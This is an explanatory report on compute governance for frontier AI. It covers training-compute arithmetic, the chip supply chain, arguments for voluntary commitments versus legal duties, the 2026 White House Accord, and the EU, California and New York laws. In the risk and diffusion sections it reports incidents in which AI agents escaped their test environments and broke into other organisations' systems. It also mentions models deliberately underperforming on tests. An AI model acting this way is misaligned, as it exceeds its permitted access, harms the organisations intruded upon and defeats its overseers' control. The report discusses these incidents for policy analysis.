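# Compute governance and policy frameworks for AGI development and deployment

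## What compute is and why it can be governed

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence how people build, release and use artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the computing power used to train, improve or run AI systems. Governments already subsidise it, restrict its export and, in some places, attach legal duties to very large amounts of it. Most proposals focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of these companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies as AGI, and people who use the term often disagree about how close it is.

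Four risks motivate most of the proposals. The first is misuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists biological weapons, large-scale influence operations and surveillance of whole populations. The second is loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot reliably stop it. Small-scale cases have already occurred. In the summer of 2026, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The third risk is racing, which makes the first two worse because a company or state that fears falling behind has reason to skimp on safety. The fourth is the concentration of power in whichever firm or government controls the strongest systems. Compute governance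 could reduce this last risk or add to it, since Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could themselves centralise power.

Much of the current argument also depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note on US technology controls, treats RSI as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and optimise chip operations. Rhodium considers "full" RSI, in which models build their successors without human intervention, not yet possible but perhaps near. Analysts disagree about whether full RSI would give the front-runner a decisive lead or unfold gradually.

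### Training, inference and research

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a huge table of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer's computers run text through the network in tokens (roughly, word fragments), measure how badly it predicts each next token, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Researchers have found that the error falls along a smooth curve as they add parameters, data and compute, a regularity called a scaling law. Sastry and colleagues caution that a lower error does not reliably predict performance on any particular task, but developers have invested heavily based on the general trend. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Chip performance per dollar took two years or more to double, so much of the growth came from buying more chips.

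The size of a training run is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm works backwards to find the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

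6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is a bit under half the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at a precision common in training. The run would then take 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 25 million chip-hours. One chip would need more than 2,800 years, while 16,000 chips working together would need about 65 days if nothing broke. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives 10^25 FLOP as the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and this run would exceed it.

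Inference, the running of a trained model, takes far less compute per token, about 2 FLOP for each parameter. For the same model that is 8 × 10^11 FLOP a token. After 45 trillion tokens, though, inference would have used as much compute as the whole training run. A billion users drawing a thousand tokens a day each would reach that total in 45 days. More compute for inference can also increase what a model can do. Developers can run many copies in parallel and keep the best answer, and with more chips they can run more copies on separate jobs.

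Research compute is the compute a developer uses to make AI more capable, through experiments, training, and AI agents that do research. The final training run of a released model is only part of it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments raise capability indirectly, by helping developers find algorithms that get more out of the same chips.

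Research compute has diminishing returns because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading US developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The estimate is rough, but it shows why a count of training FLOP alone is an incomplete measure of a developer's strength.

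### From chip design to data centre

The chain begins with design. Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's supply most of the rest, according to Epoch AI data in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). AMD sells competing chips, Huawei is the main Chinese designer, and Meta and Microsoft design their own chips on a much smaller scale. Older accounts often give Nvidia over 90% because they use its share of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, Nvidia's kind of chip), which excludes Google's and Amazon's custom chips.

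Chip factories print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines for it. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. One buyer, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, uses them to make the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest.

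Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit in the same package as the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. CXMT, a Chinese firm, is building up its own production.

China has a parallel but much weaker chain. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has stayed at the older "7-nanometre" generation because export controls deny it the best equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, a deliberately generous assumption, they would amount to about 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power. In a Hudson Institute publication, David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1–2% of US production. On either estimate, China depends on foreign chips for now.

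Finished chips go into servers and then into data centres, mostly those of a few very large technology companies called hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Analysts compare fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so perhaps only 16 million of those were running. Google owned around a quarter of the total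 and Meta about a tenth.

The developers best known for frontier models are often not the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, for its part, has to share Google's chips with cloud customers and with products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates what the five largest American developers had in use in December 2025:

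| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the compute then running. The 65-day run calculated above would have occupied less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet. These figures also go out of date quickly, because world capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and control of compute can change without a sale. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with some 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built for itself.

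Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Parrack puts the US advantage over China at about nine to one. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects a peak of seven to one in 2027 if the US government takes a transactional approach to China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips as Chinese when the buyer is based in China, leaves out smuggled chips, and does not track where chips are located. An American company's data centre in Malaysia therefore counts as American, even if a Chinese developer rents it. All the published estimates put the US far ahead, but the ratio depends heavily on how the analyst treats rented and smuggled chips.

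### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

AI data centers can be detected because they are large. Servers that hold eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts each, so the 16,000 chips in the example would need some 20 megawatts before cooling and networking. OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Facilities on that scale need permits and grid connections, and most show up in satellite images. A determined government could still put one underground or inside another industrial site. Inspectors also can't tell from an image of a building whether the chips inside are training a model, serving customers or simulating the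 weather.

Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability. A chip that is busy with one user's job is also unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, once someone publishes an algorithm or a model's parameters, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

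Quantifiability is the simplest of the four properties. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas talent has no good unit of measurement. Chip counts only roughly indicate performance, however, because two chips with the same peak rating can differ considerably on real work.

The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, because a government that wants to trace or withhold chips can start with a handful of companies. It is also the property most likely to erode. Ansari warns that the time left before more manufacturers compete is shrinking, while some of the hardware safeguards that depend on this concentration would take years to develop.

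All four properties apply to large clusters and weaken as the scale shrinks. A single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, and a thief who steals the parameters can run it secretly. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules on development as well as deployment, because a dangerous model still depends on a large, visible installation while it is being trained. This argument is weaker for models that need little compute to train, and it weakens as training compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability.

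### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government or other authority could do with this leverage. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and deploying advanced AI. Outside researchers already estimate this from public information. Authorities could go further by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs, or by setting up an international register of AI chips. More ambitiously, data centres could report what kind of work their chips are doing without revealing the customer's data or code. This knowledge helps officials forecast developments and enforce rules. It also matters for international agreements, because states that cannot observe each other's compute will find it hard to agree on limits.

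Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what. The US and the UK have set up national programmes that give academics access to AI computing. Allocation could also favour defensive or public-interest uses, spread capacity to more countries, pool it in a joint international project, or speed up or slow down AI progress as a whole.

Enforcement means responding to violations, most simply by cutting off the violator's access to chips. Manufacturers could also build limits into the hardware. They could restrict the connections between chips so that nobody can join large numbers of them into a training cluster, or design chips so that a risky run can't begin until several parties approve it.

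These mechanisms differ widely in readiness. Cloud companies already hold much of the billing and usage data that a reporting rule would require, while several of the hardware ideas still need basic research. The paper's 19 co-authors disagree about which mechanisms would be desirable, but they propose guardrails, including leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, building in privacy protections, and reserving compute controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. They acknowledge that exempting small-scale computing could leave some dangerous models outside the rules, such as a specialised military model that needs little compute.

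## The case for voluntary commitments and open development

The Trump administration, Nvidia, many open-source developers and some academics oppose binding limits on compute. Most of them accept that a government could count and restrict chips, but they doubt that it should, because rules written this early may restrict the wrong things and delay benefits that depend on wide use. They would rather apply ordinary law to how people use AI and leave the rest to voluntary commitments by developers.

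The administration's argument starts with competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump promised on 29 September 2026 never to "stifle" AI and said the contest with China would have no "second place". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) objects that this framing lets officials oppose any slowdown at home as strategically dangerous.

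### Gradual diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a case that doesn't depend on rivalry with China. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Once a better model exists, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity. Swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor saved little, and the big gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine.

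If that is right, societies will have time to notice problems and respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most defences belong downstream of the model. When someone asks a chatbot for a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish a shop owner from a fraudster, because both may ask for the same text. An email provider that sees a new account send ten thousand copies has a better chance of doing so.

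Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, by which they mean research on risks, monitoring of AI failures in real use, and stronger defences. They call the alternative nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful models, and they think it would fail and cause harm. As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, the authorities must watch more and more people to keep it scarce. Everyone else comes to depend on a handful of approved models, so a single flaw affects everyone who relies on them.

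Incidents in 2026 challenge this view. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. None of these incidents required anyone to adopt a product. Supporters of resilience can answer that the victims needed better security anyway, but the incidents show that harm can begin inside the developer, before the slow stages of diffusion that are supposed to provide warning.

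Recursive self-improvement raises a similar difficulty. A hospital may take years to trust a new model, but an AI company can use one in its own research the day training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies better to the economy at large than to research inside the leading laboratories, where progress is limited mostly by the time and compute that experiments need.

### Early rules and open models

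OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is a common example of misplaced early caution. In 2019 the company held back the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and hobbyists now reproduce it cheaply. A licensing law from that year would probably have targeted language models of a size that no longer causes concern.

Critics make the same complaint about President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials had no measurements connecting either number to a particular harm. Defenders of compute thresholds usually concede this, but say that a threshold only selects which models deserve a closer look. By that reasoning, a badly chosen threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork. The objection is stronger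 against a cap, because a cap set too low stops useful work.

Open-source advocates also worry about rules that require developers to control a model after release, which would in effect forbid open release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run or alter it, and the developer can't monitor its use or recall it. Outside researchers can inspect such a model, and a hospital or a foreign government can run it without sending data to an American company.

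*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, or how much they add to what people can already do with closed models and a search engine. It found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. This was a fair criticism of the early alarm about open models, but it is a weaker guide to future releases, because open-weight models keep following the best closed models after a lag and nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

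### Who gains power from compute controls?

Complying with regulation has fixed costs. A safety team, an outside audit and a legal department might cost $5 million a year, which would be 10% of a $50 million budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one. Large companies can therefore afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business, and may even ask for them. Vice President JD Vance warned about this in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whom it would benefit. That October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the body meant to regulate it.

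The other half of the objection is that a government agency that licenses compute would know who is training what, and could refuse or cut off anyone it disliked. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations left with full access. He thought this could be worse than the dangers the rules were supposed to prevent.

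Nvidia applies a version of the argument to hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a remote off-switch in a chip would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to give the US government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, as it does in its case for selling to China, but the engineering concern is real because any mechanism that can disable a million chips is a valuable target.

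Supporters of compute rules have four main replies: high thresholds, narrow remits, independent oversight and sunset clauses.

High thresholds deal best with the burden on small firms. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an H100 needs 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to perform 10^26 FLOP. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run costs roughly $140 million, which no small start-up spends. But if performance per dollar doubles every two years, the same run will cost about $17 million after six years. Someone will therefore have to keep raising the threshold to protect small firms, and incumbents will lobby whoever sets it.

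A narrow remit would restrict what the agency may collect and why. The agency might record the size, location and owner of large clusters but have no access to customers' data, and the law could forbid other agencies from using the records. Oversight by courts and an independent inspector would give companies a way to appeal. A sunset clause would end the agency's powers unless the legislature renewed them. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Congress put one on Section 702, a foreign surveillance power that also collects Americans' messages, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

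These safeguards would reduce the danger without removing it. Any comparison must also be with the current market, which is already highly concentrated. Voluntary arrangements can favour insiders too, since their terms, unlike a statute's, need not be public. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House kept the document private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) demanded its release, arguing that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews frontier models.

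### Legal objections

American opponents of compute rules also make several legal arguments, the best of which concerns executive authority. Biden's executive order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industrial production and gather information about it. Critics argued that Congress never meant the law to support open-ended reporting by AI companies in peacetime. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. A cap on training compute based on an old law would be vulnerable under both decisions, though a new Act of Congress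 would solve this particular problem.

Mandatory rules on AI development raise unsettled constitutional questions. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Someone who wants to publish model parameters could try to extend that reasoning, although the argument is harder to make for numbers that no human can read. A limit on the number of chips in a cluster looks more like regulation of conduct than of speech. Reporting duties raise the issue of compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. A requirement to report compute would probably fare better, because a FLOP total is more plainly factual than a company's definition of hate speech.

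Inspections raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for guest records before complying. Cloud companies could ask for the same protection for customer records. Owners of idled chips might also claim compensation for a taking of property, but American courts seldom grant it when the property still has a profitable use.

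Some states have passed laws against compute limits. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) lets the state restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act doesn't bind the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds that include interference with interstate commerce.

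### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's main alternative to regulation is a short voluntary agreement. Before that, an executive order in June 2026 asked developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

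On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

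Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea for the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed, so the Accord covers the leading developers but not most of the companies that rent compute to them.

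The signatories agreed to four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
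3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that fixes happen.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, and the text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. For now the Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The four layers contain no compute threshold, no penalty and no requirement to publish the auditor's findings. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the Accord might face a deception case under existing consumer law, but the Accord's general wording would make a breach hard to prove.

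The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety |
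| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may start a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against exist. Those standards are only an "aim" in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

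Still, the Accord produced dated commitments nine weeks after it was signed, far faster than Congress usually legislates, and its language on unintended access responds directly to the summer's hacking incidents. Companies can revise their controls as they learn, and legislators can later copy whatever worked. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the Accord as only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

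### Can companies police themselves?

Other critics think the administration has regulated too little. Dave Karpf, writing twelve days before the signing, objected to self-regulation in general and to Amodei's plan for slowing AI development in particular. The plan would place evaluators from outside groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, inside each company with access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

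Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, many will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. If they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in the company's success. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. The argument closely fits the Accord's third layer, where the company also chooses and hires its own auditor.

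Companies have a patchy record on earlier voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the pledges the Biden administration collected from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not check.

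News about OpenAI in September 2026 supports both sides. The day before the Accord, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. But an internal team of the kind the Accord describes is only useful if executives listen to it, and on the day of the Accord, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

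Companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so payment can't be the whole problem. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and punish bad work. It also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, under threat of prison for knowingly false statements. The Accord's auditors have no such inspector. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

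## The case for legal duties on the largest developers

The Accord leaves the companies to judge whether they have kept their promises. Under a legal duty, a regulator can demand evidence and punish a company that falls short. The EU, California and New York have all passed such laws, with the same basic design. They use a training compute threshold to select a few developers, who must assess their models for severe risks, disclose their safety measures and report dangerous incidents.

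*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for treating these developers differently. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them before release. Once a model is widely available, its developer can't reliably stop people from misusing it. The abilities also spread, because others can steal the model or reproduce it. The paper describes self-regulation as a useful first step but probably not enough. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is awkward because incumbents are suspected of favouring rules that burden their competitors. The paper does recommend precautions against regulatory capture, such as a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated.

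### Training compute as a first filter

A regulator can't examine every model, and most models don't need to be examined. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best available measure for the initial selection of which models to examine.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate the size of a planned training run, such as the earlier example of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, before they rent any chips. The law can therefore require them to protect the model against theft during training. A threshold based on abilities or user numbers couldn't do this, because neither can be measured until the model exists.

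Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on one test to stay below a threshold based on it, and lose almost nothing. But if the developer cuts training compute without improving its algorithms, it gets a weaker model. A cloud company can also check a developer's compute total against its own usage records.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers because they can't afford large runs, though this is less true at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP of compute costs about $70 million, using more optimistic assumptions than the previous section, which calculated $140 million. They put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at only $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

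The case for these duties is weakest where it links compute to danger. A lower training error is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and abilities are an even rougher guide to risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that it should trigger only requirements that are easy to meet and reverse, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Similarly, American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before ordering a full study of a site.

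Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, later argued that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a related objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He wrote that rules based on size could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

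Supporters can handle specialised models well by writing separate rules for them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, for example, set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Supporters have more trouble with general-purpose models that match last year's frontier models using much less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that compute thresholds are an imperfect filter and looks for ways to close the gaps. One gap is that a developer can build on an existing model, which makes its own training run look small.

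The EU has a partial remedy. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, as EY (2025) notes, and the Commission then decides.

### The laws compared

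The first three laws in the table are on the books. The other two are history, but they shaped what followed.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
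| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
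| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Notify the government of training plans; report security measures and safety test results | Department of Commerce | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute | Write a safety plan; be able to shut the model down; hire outside auditors; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | State attorney general | For the most serious violations, 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |

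The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model is at 3.6 times the EU threshold, so its developer would have the full set of duties to the Commission. It is at 36% of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so neither state law would cover it. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 would not have covered it either. At $2 per chip-hour, its 25 million chip-hours cost about $50 million, half of SB 1047's cost threshold, and the order's lower biological threshold would not apply to a model trained on ordinary text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, used about this much training compute.

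Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, and at that rate developers cross the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in only 20 months. In practice, the lower EU threshold keeps older and cheaper models under supervision, along with the companies that are a year or two behind the leaders.

A model's compute total also depends on which stages of training are counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute used and rarely more than 14%. The EU and California count the later stages as well. An extra 14% would bring the example model to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still well below the 10^26 threshold. The model would cross that threshold only if later training used almost 1.8 times as much compute as the original run. That seemed very unlikely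 in 2024, but developers have since moved much more of their compute into later training.

The penalties differ more than the thresholds do. The two EU limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and above that the maximum fine grows with turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's $1 million penalty is about 0.7% of the cost of a $140 million training run, so a large developer could treat it as an expense, although a public case by the attorney general would also damage its reputation. Under SB 1047, a first serious violation involving the same run could have cost $14 million.

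The revenue tests protect small companies better than a compute threshold alone, but they also exempt well-funded companies with little revenue from some duties. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. In California, such a company would not have to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to publish reports on any frontier model it released and report critical incidents.

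### Testing, release and incident reports

Once a model crosses the threshold, Article 55 of the AI Act requires its developer to evaluate it, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission counts loss of control among these risks.

California relies more on disclosure. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to ZwillGen (2025), the developer must update the framework every year. The state doesn't prescribe what a good framework contains, but it can penalise a company that breaks its own. A cautious company may take on more legal risk than a careless one, because it has made more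 promises that it could break. Supporters reply that customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the published frameworks.

EU law requires developers to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the European market, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, explained in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* in July 2026. Developers run the tests themselves, though, and may release a model without waiting for approval. SB 53 requires no particular test, but large developers must summarize their risk assessments in the report they publish with a new model.

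Staged release remains mostly a proposal. A developer would first give a model to a small group, watch for serious problems, and widen access if none appeared. Anderljung and colleagues want standard protocols that tie the type of release to the assessed risk, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. The benefit is clearest for a model that is good at hacking, because software companies can use the delay to find and fix flaws in their own products. None of the three laws in force or pending sets out a schedule of stages. The closest American equivalent is the 30 days of voluntary early access that the June 2026 executive order requests. Staging also does little for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

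Developers must also report serious incidents, but the laws define these incidents differently and set different deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

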